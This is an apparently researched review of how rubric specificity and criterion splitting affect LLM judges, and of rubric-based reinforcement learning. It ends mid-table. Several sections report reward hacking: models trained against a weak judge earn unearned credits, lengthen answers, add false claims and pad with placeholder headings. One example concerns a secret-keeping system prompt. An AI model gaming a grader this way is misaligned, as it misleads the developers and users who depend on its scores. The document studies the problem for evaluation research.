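Stating the answer should help most in subjects that language models know poorly. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) covers one such subject, with 103 questions about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. Native speakers wrote the questions and rubrics and graded 302 answers from three models. Five models then graded the same answers, except those from their own company's models.

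These rubrics had to follow the rule from *Chasing the Tail* about naming Ottawa instead of "the capital of Canada", and they label each criterion as explicit or implicit. One question asks what Iraqis call the 25,000 and 10,000 dinar notes. Two explicit criteria state the names, which come from the red and green of the notes, so a judge can mark those criteria without knowing any Iraqi slang. An implicit criterion in the same rubric requires "authentic Iraqi dialect and natural phrasing". A judge has to know how Iraqis speak to mark that one, because no short criterion could list every natural phrase.

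The judges' scores differed from the native speakers' by an average of 10.2 to 13.0 percentage points, depending on the judge. All five judges were less accurate on cultural questions than on linguistic ones, by 1.8 to 4.8 points. Abdoli and colleagues attribute this to implicit cultural criteria, which require a sense of what a native speaker would find appropriate, while linguistic criteria often name a word or grammatical form to look for.

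That explanation is plausible, but the benchmark doesn't test it directly. It compares two kinds of question, each with both explicit and implicit criteria, and Abdoli and colleagues leave comparing the two kinds of criteria to future work. Cultural questions may be harder to grade for other reasons. For example, the scores are percentages of the available positive points after penalties, so differences in the size of the penalties could also widen the gap.

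Four of the five judges were too lenient on average, by 2.0 to 6.6 points, while GPT-5.4 was 1.1 points too strict. Part of this leniency comes from the study's design. The native speakers wrote negative criteria only for errors they had already found in a given answer, so on those criteria a judge could miss an error but never wrongly report one. Each answer also had only one native speaker, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference between judge and native speaker is ordinary disagreement between people.

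### Specific and general rubrics on the same answers

*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared rubrics of different detail by testing whether judges from the Qwen family of open models scored good answers to HealthBench questions higher than bad ones. With no rubric, the judge gave a single overall score. The general rubric had five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, that applied to every question. A more detailed rubric had 37 criteria shared by many questions, and the most detailed had the criteria physicians had written for the specific question.

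Judges identified the good answer most reliably with question-specific criteria, and they did better with shared criteria than with no rubric. With the coarser rubrics, they often marked the same criteria as met for both answers, so the answers tied. A criterion such as "discusses dosing" has the same weakness, since a good answer and a bad one can both meet it.

The test was probably easy, though. Physicians wrote the good answers. To produce the bad ones, Dhole and Agichtein gave a language model the question and criteria from unrelated questions, and told it to meet those criteria. The resulting answers are likely to miss most of the criteria for the actual question. A harder test would use two similar answers that differ in one important fact.

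The specific rubrics also differed from the general ones in more than whether they stated the answer, because a criterion can be specific to one question and still leave the judge to decide what a good answer contains. *RubricRAG* gives an example of each kind of criterion for a question from a woman in labour at a small rural health post without a surgical unit. One physician's criterion is that she should raise her hips and avoid pushing the cord back in if the umbilical cord slips out ahead of the baby. For the same question, a model with no examples to follow wrote "Provides clear, actionable steps for contacting emergency services or arranging transport". The second criterion fits the situation, but the judge has to decide what good steps would be.

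Dhole and Agichtein then compared scores from model-written and physician-written rubrics for the same answers. The rank correlation was 0.426 when the model had no examples to follow and 0.545 when it saw physicians' rubrics for similar questions, the method *RubricRAG* is named after. The model's criteria were also more specific with these examples.

Greater detail may not explain all of this improvement. The physicians' answers averaged −0.035 under the rubrics written without examples, compared with 0.366 under the physicians' own rubrics, and some criteria in the first set seem to have the wrong sign. One published criterion deducts five points if the answer "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications", which it should do. A judge who applies that criterion literally will penalize a good answer, however much the judge knows.

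### Specific criteria that judges still misread

Stating the answer doesn't ensure that the judge will apply it correctly. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,458 pairs of an output and a criterion, each with a human verdict. Some outputs were research reports, averaging about 7,100 tokens (pieces of words), and others were records of coding assistants at work, averaging about 49,400. The researchers removed criteria that were subjective, combined several requirements or depended on missing information, so the judges' remaining errors come mostly from reading and reasoning.

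They scored 18 models by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met criteria that the judge marks as met and the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. A judge that marked every criterion as met would score 50%.

| | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) |
| Human reference | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Weakest model | 51.6% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 61.7% (Llama 3.1 8B) |

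With well-written criteria, the best judges were about as accurate as people. The weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, was close to guessing on research reports, which suggests that Lin's argument for cheap judges holds only for models above some level of ability. If a model can't find and interpret the relevant passage, having the answer in the criterion won't help. But Llama 3.1 8B dates from 2024, and several other small models did far better. Qwen3.5-9B, which is similar in size, reached 88.1% on research reports.

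When grading research reports, 13 of the 18 models were more accurate on criteria about dates and numbers than on criteria about reasoning. GPT-5.4, for instance, scored 93.3% on dates and numbers and 86.4% on reasoning. This is consistent with exact values being easier to check, although the categories don't show whether the criterion itself states the value.

Peng and colleagues read the judges' explanations and found two main kinds of error. In the first, the judge accepts partial evidence as enough. In their example, a coding assistant has hidden instructions never to reveal passwords and never to mention that rule. A user asks for a key, and the assistant refuses but cites the rule. The criterion clearly requires the assistant to avoid quoting or paraphrasing its instructions, but the judge marks it as met because the assistant kept the key secret, which is a related but separate requirement.

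In the second kind, the judge instead adds a requirement that the criterion doesn't contain, such as a particular wording or an explanation. If a criterion says "recommends 10 mg/kg", the judge might reject a reply that recommends that dose because it doesn't justify the figure. An author can guard against this by saying what isn't required, for example that any equivalent wording or unit is acceptable.

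Peng and colleagues compared three leading judge models, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that they mostly made different mistakes. The models' sets of errors overlapped on average by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. If the criteria were causing most of the errors, the models would probably have misjudged the same criteria.

Even a specific criterion can be worded confusingly. One HealthBench criterion that Han and Kim used fails any answer that asks the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded a made-up reply containing only a follow-up question. It correctly explained that the reply should fail, but then marked the criterion as met. It apparently used "met" to mean that the fault was present. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation. The rule in *Chasing the Tail* that "yes" should always mean a good answer avoids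 this confusion.

Some essay questions have no correct answer to state. Lin's judges scored the six models' essays within 0.04 of one another, both with a scheme of up to 26 levels and with no guidance. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart. Without human markers, we can't know which. Han and Kim also cite a study of essay scoring and instruction following by Huynh and colleagues, in which examples and added context tended to bring judges' ratings closer to people's, while more complex rubrics tended to move them further away. For essays, it may be better to show the judge a few marked examples than to keep adding criteria.

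### Letting the judge look it up

A judge with tools could find the answer itself instead of relying on the criterion. The relevant tools either run calculations and checks on the text of the reply or search for outside information.

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* describes a judge that can run up to three short Python programs per response to check criteria such as word counts, forbidden terms, formats and arithmetic. Its instructions allow it to cite a program's result only if the program returned one. A larger model produced the judge's training examples, and 58.9% of the gradings in them used a program. The judge assesses criteria about meaning by reading the response.

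A calculating tool can confirm that 40 × 65 × 0.3 equals 780, but it can't establish that 0.3 is the right factor or that 150 mEq is a safe first dose. The criterion therefore still has to supply the correct figure. The tool can then convert units or check the arithmetic, steps where a judge that only reads might make mistakes.

Other systems let judges search for evidence, which could fill gaps in their knowledge. But the judge then has to choose a source and interpret it, and it can make mistakes in doing so. A search for a drug dose may return figures for adults and children, or guidelines from two countries, and two judges could choose different ones. When Peng and colleagues selected their criteria, they treated a requirement for the "most up-to-date" information as impossible to verify unless the criterion specified a source or a date.

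A judge that searches would also look up the same dose 16 times if each question had 16 answers, as in the training runs by Gunjal and colleagues. Whoever writes the criterion could look it up once and have someone check it. Storing one search result would avoid the repeated searches, but that result would in effect be a stated answer that nobody has checked.

Search makes more sense when the answer changes, as with a current price or the holder of an office. A stated answer goes out of date, and the judge would then reject correct replies. An author who wants a fixed criterion can include the date, as in "gives the price on 1 March 2026 as £40", if the question also asks about that date. Search is also useful for claims that the author didn't foresee. A rubric might include the right dose but omit interactions with other medicines, so a judge that follows only the criteria would miss an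 invented interaction.

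## What happens when a model is trained against these criteria?

Training shifts a model's answers toward whatever earns credit, so it can expose weaknesses in a judge or rubric that comparing finished models wouldn't reveal. Mahmoud and colleagues studied this process criterion by criterion. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 science questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong judge in each field.

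The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model that developers often use for judging. The strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same criteria, but its verdicts did not affect training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

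### Credits that the panel rejects

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified new credits, which are criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had marked as unmet at the previous check. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel judges rejected it, and they weighted each credit by its criterion's weight. If the new credits have a total weight of 20, and those rejected by all three judges have a total weight of 13, the share of wrong credits is 65%.

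| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end, most of the medical model's apparent learning under the weak judge consisted of points it hadn't earned. Larger models had the same problem. Versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% in medicine and rose by about 25 percentage points.

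These percentages cover only new credits, so they are probably worse than the judge's overall record. A judge may mark a borderline criterion differently between checks for no good reason, and each flip to "met" counts as a new credit. Once the model stops improving, these flips make up a larger share of new credits, so they may explain part of the rise.

The medical model trained under the weak judge also declined on HealthBench, a separate check in which GPT-4.1 graded answers to 1,000 questions. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (the paper reports 25%, but its published scores give 19%). The model trained under the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

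The panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges' decisions with those of medical and science experts on a separate set of answers. The panel members had macro F1 scores of 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100, the strong judge about 80, and the weak judge 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. By this measure the panel was hardly better than the strong judge, so some of the "wrong" credits in the strong-judge runs may be the panel's own mistakes. The weak judge was only about four to six points behind the strong one. A modest difference in accuracy on ordinary answers can evidently grow large when a model trains against the judge for hundreds of steps.

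*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) found the same pattern with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. On HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult HealthBench questions, the score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, kept rising to 72%. Late in training, GPT-4o-mini gave credit and Sonnet did not on about 40% of all criteria. Many late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. The replication isn't fully independent, because both teams work mainly at Scale AI and used the same source of rubrics and the same weak judge.

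A developer who can't afford a panel can look for a warning sign in the model itself. Mahmoud and colleagues collected the model's answers with the rubric in its instructions, then compared how likely the model was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The closer the two likelihoods, the more the model has learned to write such answers without seeing the rubric. When the model was trained with the weak judge, this measure stopped improving within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak judge's score kept rising.

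The panel gave the untrained medical model 0.75 when the model could see the criteria and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training under the weak judge never raised the score without the criteria above 0.38. Much of the difference between seeing and not seeing the criteria is unsurprising, because a model that can read the criteria can read the answers they state.

### How the judges went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted all 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion, the training judge's explanation and the panel's objections, and wrote one sentence about what the judge had failed to enforce. A smaller model then assigned each sentence to a category. The examples in the table are invented for one of the paper's medical criteria, which requires the answer to say that plasma (the liquid part of blood) increases more than red cells during pregnancy, diluting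 the blood.

| The judge's error | Share of cases | An answer it might wrongly credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Says that plasma increases more than red cells, but not that this dilutes the blood |
| Treats unstated content as stated | 34.6% | Says that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy, leaving the judge to infer the cause |
| Matches at the wrong level of detail | 29.4% | Says that a woman's blood changes during pregnancy |

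In most of the compound cases, the answer met one condition and missed another. Such answers made up 32.9% of all wrong credits. In a further 16.6%, which the paper counts as unstated content, the answer made the main claim but omitted a required reason, contrast or qualification. So in about half of the wrong credits the judge accepted an incomplete answer, and splitting the criteria might have prevented many of them.

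In 21.1% of all cases, the judge checked only whether the answer was on the right topic. The criteria in these cases demanded something more precise, so a judge can treat a specific assertion as a topic mention. Such a judge will pass an answer that recommends an overdose even when the criterion states the right dose, which wastes the author's work in finding that dose.

The specific wording still has an advantage, because a more careful judge can use it to reject the overdose. The strong judge wrongly gave credit about a seventh as many times as the weak one.

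The mix of errors was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign of fundamental limits in checking rubrics. It could also reflect the rubrics themselves, since both judges graded the same kinds of criteria, many of which may have been compound. The exact shares are uncertain because models did the sorting, and GPT-5.4, which described the errors, was also on the panel that identified them.

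### Do topic mentions inflate scores more?

If topic mentions are easier to satisfy without giving a correct answer, a model should gain more on them during training. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical questions, and compared the original model with the one trained under the strong judge. The table shows the gains in percentage points. Its last column covers HealthBench, whose criteria were not used in training.

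| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after | Gain | Gain on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic mention | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | +23.4 | +8.6 |
| List of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | +18.1 | +10.7 |
| Specific assertion | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | +12.5 | +8.6 |
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | +34.9 | +10.8 |
| Style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | +5.7 | +1.2 |
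| No errors in the answer | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | +2.9 | +4.7 |
| Something the answer must avoid | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −6.3 | −4.5 |

On the training rubrics, topic mentions gained 23.4 points and specific assertions gained 12.5, but this does not show that topic mentions are nearly twice as easy to exploit. Topic mentions started higher, so the proportional increases were closer, at 67% and 60%. Topic mentions also had so little weight that they contributed less than one point to the overall rise of 13.5 points, while specific assertions contributed about six. On HealthBench, both gained 8.6 points.

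The categories are also unreliable. The published example of a specific assertion in HealthBench requires the answer to give reasons for seeking healthcare advice, "such as the risk of venous ulceration", so other reasons would also be accepted. The example of a list requires the answer to explain that venous dermatitis (a skin condition caused by poor circulation) shares features with other skin conditions, which is a specific assertion. If the model often confused the two categories, the real difference could be larger or smaller than the table shows.

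A large gain also doesn't prove that a model is exploiting a criterion. The model may really have learned to cover more topics, which is easier than getting them right. The analysis is correlational, with one training run for each combination of field and judge. A proper test would train two copies of a model on the same questions, one with criteria that reward mentioning a topic and the other with criteria that require specific assertions about the same content.

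*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the source of the criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues used, comes closer to such a test. Several language models each draft criteria for a question using a sample answer, and another step merges the drafts. A model then compares two very good answers and adds stricter criteria. For example, "Is the code correct?" becomes a requirement that the code handle an unusual input within a given running time.

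Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*, once with the original criteria and once with new ones. The model scored 47.7 on HealthBench with the original criteria and 62.1 with the new ones. Specificity may explain only part of this large difference. The new criteria combined drafts from several leading models, and *RubricHub* has more than 30 criteria per medical question on average. HealthBench's own rubric also mostly rewards answers for what they include, so a model trained to include more will tend to score well on it.

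### Longer answers with more false claims

A specific assertion rewards an answer for containing a statement but doesn't penalize anything else in the answer, even if the judge applies it perfectly. Suppose a rubric has ten such criteria with equal weights. A short answer makes ten claims, of which four match the rubric and one is false. A long answer makes 30 claims, of which seven match and three are false. Both have an error rate of 10%, but the long answer scores 0.7 while the short one scores 0.4, and the long answer gives the reader three false claims instead of one.

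In the medical run with the strong judge, the average answer similarly grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of incorrect claims rose. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at eight stages of training. Answers that met more of the specific assertions tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect relationship) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.16). The proportion of claims that were incorrect was practically unrelated to the number of assertions met (−0.01). For topic mentions, the correlation with that proportion was 0.09, which slightly favours specific assertions, but the difference is too small to rely on.

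The three panel models then compared the trained model with the original in two ways. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
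| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The 78.4% figure may overstate the decline. Individually, the three models preferred the original on only 68% to 73% of questions. They were also told to score an answer that lists many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it favours the original model's shorter answers. Judges without a rubric also have to rely on their own medical knowledge, which Lin's exam experiment suggests is a handicap. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 here.

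Still, all three models rated the trained model's answers as less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A stronger training judge reduced the loss of quality but didn't eliminate it. By GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one. In science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31.

One way to describe the problem is with a simple equation from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026):

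judge's score = true quality + bias + random error

Reward hacking means raising the score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. In this equation, it happens when training increases the bias, for example because the judge gives higher scores to long or confident answers. This explanation fits the weak-judge runs well. But the equation has no separate term for a requirement that the rubric omits, and even an unbiased judge would reward extra claims if the rubric didn't penalize false ones.

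In this study's rubrics, criteria that reward an answer for including something held 90.2% of the weight, and those that penalize errors or unwanted content held 8.6%. On HealthBench, the split was 76.1% to 22.5%. Penalties for known errors would help correct the imbalance, although a rubric writer can't foresee every false claim. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train with a different balance, so the imbalance is a plausible but unproven cause of the decline.

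### Changing the criteria during training

A fixed rubric also becomes less useful as the model improves, because a criterion that every answer to a question meets no longer helps distinguish between those answers in training. *RARE* (2026) tracks this in training on video scripts, where the share of initial criteria on which all eight scripts in a group had at some point received full credit grew over time. In one experiment, two copies of a partly trained model were trained for 20 more steps, one with the original criteria and one with revised criteria. The revised criteria led to better results.

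*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original criteria and adds new ones at every training step. The current model and a comparison model, which is either the original model or the version from the previous step, each answer the question eight times. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in pairs and writes a new weighted criterion for any difference the rubric doesn't cover. About eight new criteria per question remain after duplicates are merged, and the judge marks the answers against both the old and new criteria.

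Rezaei and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One reply adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and another adds that the white solid dissolves slightly in acid. Both get full marks. Rezaei and colleagues think the rubric should reward the claim about specificity, and they consider the one about acid irrelevant. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion that rewarded the claim about specificity would train the model to repeat a mistake.

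In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on general questions with human-written rubrics. The table shows how often, in percent, judges preferred its answers on two public benchmarks. The middle column adjusts for answer length.

| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written criteria | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
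| The same, plus fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| The same, plus criteria from comparison with the original model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| The same, plus criteria from comparison with the previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Training with human-written criteria alone raised the AlpacaEval result by 16.4 points, but the gain disappeared after adjusting for length. Mahmoud and colleagues similarly found that rubric training produces longer answers that judges don't necessarily find better. Adding criteria during training improved the length-adjusted result by a modest but more convincing 2.4 to 3.5 points.

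Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for adding criteria. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, of which the rubric contains only some. The training update from the incomplete rubric then differs from the ideal update by at most

S × (total weight of the missing criteria)

where S depends on how sensitive the model's answers are to changes in its parameters. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit. The argument assumes that the judge marks correctly and that each new criterion really belongs in the complete set, which the limewater example shows can't be taken for granted.

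Most of the added criteria don't state an answer. For a question about making a particular ring-shaped molecule from glyoxal, the human-written rubric names the starting material and the product. One added criterion asks for a synthesis that is "mechanistically plausible", so the judge has to know enough chemistry to decide. This is partly because o3-mini's instructions require it to base every new criterion on one of the two answers, not on its own knowledge. If neither answer contains the right fact, the method can't add it. The instructions also require positive weights, so the method can reward "avoids irrelevant detail" but can't deduct points for a fault. Another drawback, according to *EvoRubrics* (2026), is that the method depends on a strong external model throughout training.

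*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a single Qwen3-8B both to write the criteria and to answer the questions. When a rubric fails to separate varied answers to a question, the method saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and rewards new rubrics for widening the score gap between them. During training, the share of criteria with concrete expected values rose from 10.1% to 18.0%, while the share of very short criteria, which the paper treats as bare labels, fell from 20.9% to 9.9%.

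This suggests that specific criteria help to tell similar answers apart, since the reward gave no direct credit for concrete values. The measure of bare labels is crude, though, because it counts any criterion of up to 40 characters, including specific ones such as "recommends 10 mg/kg". The resulting model averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for the best competing method, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of specificity. The reward also treats the old rubric's ranking of the two answers as correct, so a criterion that states a false value could earn a high reward if the higher-ranked answer contains the same error.

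Yang and colleagues leave the criteria unchanged but ignore a random selection of them at each step. A model can then rely less on a trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary to appear well organized. Ignoring about half the criteria raised the average late-training score given by the stronger judge from 28.2% to 30.1% on HealthBench-Hard, and from 50.4% to 57.4% on a set of research questions. On HealthBench-Hard, the benefit was greatest for criteria about taking the user's situation into account. The share of these criteria met rose from 31.3% to 44.0%, while the share of communication criteria met hardly changed. The method slows the decline but doesn't correct a faulty criterion, which still counts whenever it isn't ignored. *RubricArmor* (2026) therefore recommends repairing the criteria before training begins.

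## How finely should a requirement be split?

An atomic criterion tests only one requirement. *Chasing the Tail*, by Zhang and colleagues, gives an example of a faulty criterion, which requires a response to identify George Washington as the first US president and mention that he served two terms. A reply that names Washington but says he served three terms meets one of the two requirements, but the judge can give only one verdict. The corrected version has one criterion for the name and another for the two terms.

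*Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, defines a criterion as atomic if a response cannot be both right and wrong under it. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* lists bundled criteria as a fault because they prevent consistent partial credit. They can also cause grading errors. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted cases of wrongly given credit and found that 36% came from accepting responses that met only part of a compound criterion.

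The word "and" often signals a compound criterion, but it isn't a reliable test. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that draw on several mental skills at once, splits a criterion about Ares in two: he is the god of war, and he is the son of Zeus and Hera. The second criterion still contains an "and", and a reply could name the right father but the wrong mother. Keeping the parents together is reasonable if the question treats parentage as one fact.

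### One criterion or three

Suppose the right advice for a child is 10 mg/kg every 8 hours, with a check of kidney function. An author could write one criterion worth 6 points, "recommends 10 mg/kg every 8 hours and checks kidney function", or three criteria worth 2 points each, for the dose, the interval and the kidney check. Now suppose a reply gives the right dose and interval but never mentions the kidneys.

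| Criterion | Weight | Correct verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **As one:** recommends 10 mg/kg every 8 hours and checks kidney function | 6 | not met | 0 |
| **As three:** recommends 10 mg/kg per dose | 2 | met | 2 |
| Recommends a dose every 8 hours | 2 | met | 2 |
| Says to check kidney function | 2 | not met | 0 |

Under the single criterion, a strict judge gives the reply 0/6, while a lenient judge who is satisfied with the dose and interval wrongly gives it 6/6. Under the three criteria, it gets 4/6, or 0.67, and the failed criterion shows what it left out. A single mistake by the judge also changes the score by only 2 points instead of 6.

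The difference matters in training too. Suppose a requirement has three parts and a model writes four replies. Two replies get two parts right, one gets one right and one gets none. A strict judge gives all four a zero on the compound criterion, so that criterion can't help the model improve. With one criterion per part, the scores are 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and training makes the two better replies more likely.

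Another way to give partial credit is to allow a third verdict. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tells rubric writers to use criteria that a judge can mark "yes", "part" or "no", and to avoid criteria so mechanical that "part" rarely applies. If "part" earned half the points, the reply above would get 3/6, but so would a reply that only mentioned the kidney check, because the verdict doesn't record which part was right. A middle verdict makes more sense for a quality that comes in degrees, such as how well a response supports its argument.

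### Earlier ways of counting facts

Researchers were splitting answers into small units long before language models were used to judge them. In 2003, the question-answering evaluations at TREC, a series run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, included questions that asked for a definition or a short account of a person. Assessors listed the facts a good answer could contain, called nuggets, and marked each as vital or acceptable. Only vital nuggets counted towards completeness, but each nugget of either type in an answer added 100 characters to the length allowed without penalty.

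The Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2004, applies a similar idea to summaries. Several people summarize the same text, and annotators identify the pieces of content in their summaries, called content units. Each unit's weight is the number of summaries it appears in, so a unit found in four summaries has a weight of 4. The weights therefore depend on what several writers chose to include rather than on one author's opinion.

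FActScore (2023) uses a language model to split the answer being graded, a generated biography, into short statements called atomic facts. The score is the share of these facts that a source such as Wikipedia supports. This can catch false claims that no rubric author foresaw, but it does little to detect omissions, since a biography can leave out almost everything and still contain only supported statements.

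### Facts that belong together

In the kidney example, three criteria are probably one too many. A dose of 10 mg/kg every 8 hours comes to 30 mg/kg a day. Another reply that recommends a kidney check and 10 mg/kg every 2 hours would also get 4/6, even though the child would receive 120 mg/kg a day, four times the intended amount.

The dose and interval make sense only together, so it is better to put them in one criterion, "recommends 10 mg/kg every 8 hours", worth 4 points, and the kidney check in another, "says to check kidney function", worth 2. A reply that omits only the kidney check then gets 4/6, while one whose only error is a dangerous interval gets 2/6.

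The same applies to the fluid question in *Chasing the Tail*, where the correct answer is 180 mL/hour for the first hour and 84 mL/hour for the next five. If each rate and each period had its own criterion, a reply that swapped the rates would pass all four, though the child would receive 84 + 5 × 180 = 984 mL instead of 600 mL. An author can safely write one criterion for each period, as long as it includes the rate for that period.

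A useful test is whether one part would still help the reader if the other were wrong. Someone who wrongly believes that Washington served three terms still benefits from knowing that he was the first president. A number with the wrong unit, or a legal deadline from the wrong country, is no help.

Each new criterion must also make sense without the others. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh et al., 2026), a system that generates rubrics automatically, shows the judge only the response and one criterion, without the original question. The judge couldn't apply "gives it every 8 hours" without knowing what "it" is, so *Rubricon*'s writing guide forbids references from one criterion to another. The corrected criteria about Washington follow this rule by repeating his name.

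### Small points and vital ones

Splitting can unintentionally change the balance of a rubric. Tkachenko and colleagues label criteria as critical, major or minor, with weights of 5, 3 and 1. Suppose the dose is critical and the kidney check is major. A reply with a tenfold overdose and a proper kidney check gets 3/8, or 0.38.

Now the author replaces the kidney criterion with four narrower ones on the blood test, the estimated filtration rate, a repeat test and other medicines that strain the kidneys, and labels all four as major. A reply that covers all four but recommends the same overdose gets 12/17, or 0.71, because the dose's share of the total weight has fallen from 63% to 29%. The author can prevent this by dividing the original 3 points equally among the four new criteria, at 0.75 each.

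Overlapping criteria can distort the score in a similar way. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* advises authors not to penalize the same error several times, and to delete the vaguer of two criteria when one contains the other. The earlier bicarbonate rubric has some overlap. It gives 5 points for the formula and 3 for the calculation, so a reply that multiplies by 3 instead of 0.3 loses 8 of the 22 points, while one that recommends the wrong dose loses only 5 for that error.

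Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, give a mathematical reason to avoid overlap. They treat each criterion as a noisy vote on which of two responses is better. The upper limit on the risk of choosing the wrong one falls as this ratio rises:

(weighted sum of the criteria's signals)² / (variance of their weighted errors)

In the simplest case, m criteria have equal weights and equally strong signals, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The ratio is then proportional to

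m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Going from 7 criteria to 20 nearly triples the formula's value if the errors are independent, but raises it only from 1.75 to 1.90 if their correlation is 0.5. Extra criteria help little when they mostly repeat what the judge has already checked.

Shen and colleagues therefore estimate which criteria tend to pass and fail together and reduce their combined influence. The method requires no human verdicts. They recommend it for open-ended tasks where quality depends on many points, and otherwise use weights proposed by a language model. For a question about a dose, unequal weights seem essential, because one fact matters far more than the rest.

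### Credit that depends on an earlier step

Some criteria are only worth meeting if the response has also met another one. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for recommending 10 mg/kg and 3 for explaining how to measure the dose with an oral syringe. A response that recommends 100 mg/kg and gives excellent measuring instructions scores 3 out of 8, although the instructions only make the overdose more likely.

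Sometimes the author can solve this by stating a value in the later criterion. Suppose a response uses the wrong dose and calculates 2,000 mg for a 20 kg child. It passes "multiplies the dose by the child's weight" but fails "says that the child needs 200 mg per dose". The stricter version, however, penalizes one mistake twice. School examiners often give credit for correct working that starts from a wrong figure, which is sensible when the aim is to test arithmetic but harder to justify when somebody might act on the answer.

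*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in training. The paper uses "false credit propagation" to mean that a criterion adds or deducts points even though the condition that makes it relevant is missing. Its method, GEAR, uses a map of the links between criteria that is specific to each question and stays the same for every response to it.

A prerequisite link, which can be weak or strong, means the later criterion deserves less credit if the earlier one fails. An activation link means the later criterion applies only in certain circumstances. For example, a penalty for omitting a warning about medical uncertainty should apply only if the response gives medical advice.

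Let a and b be the estimated probabilities that the response meets the earlier and the later criterion, and let r be the share of the later credit that remains when the earlier criterion fails. GEAR replaces b with

b × (a + (1 − a) × r)

If the later criterion depends on several others, GEAR multiplies b by one such bracket for each of them. In the syringe example, suppose the judge gives the dose criterion a 0.1 chance of being met and the measuring criterion a 0.9 chance. The table shows the results with the published values of r.

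| Link between the criteria | r | Adjusted value for measuring | Score for the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
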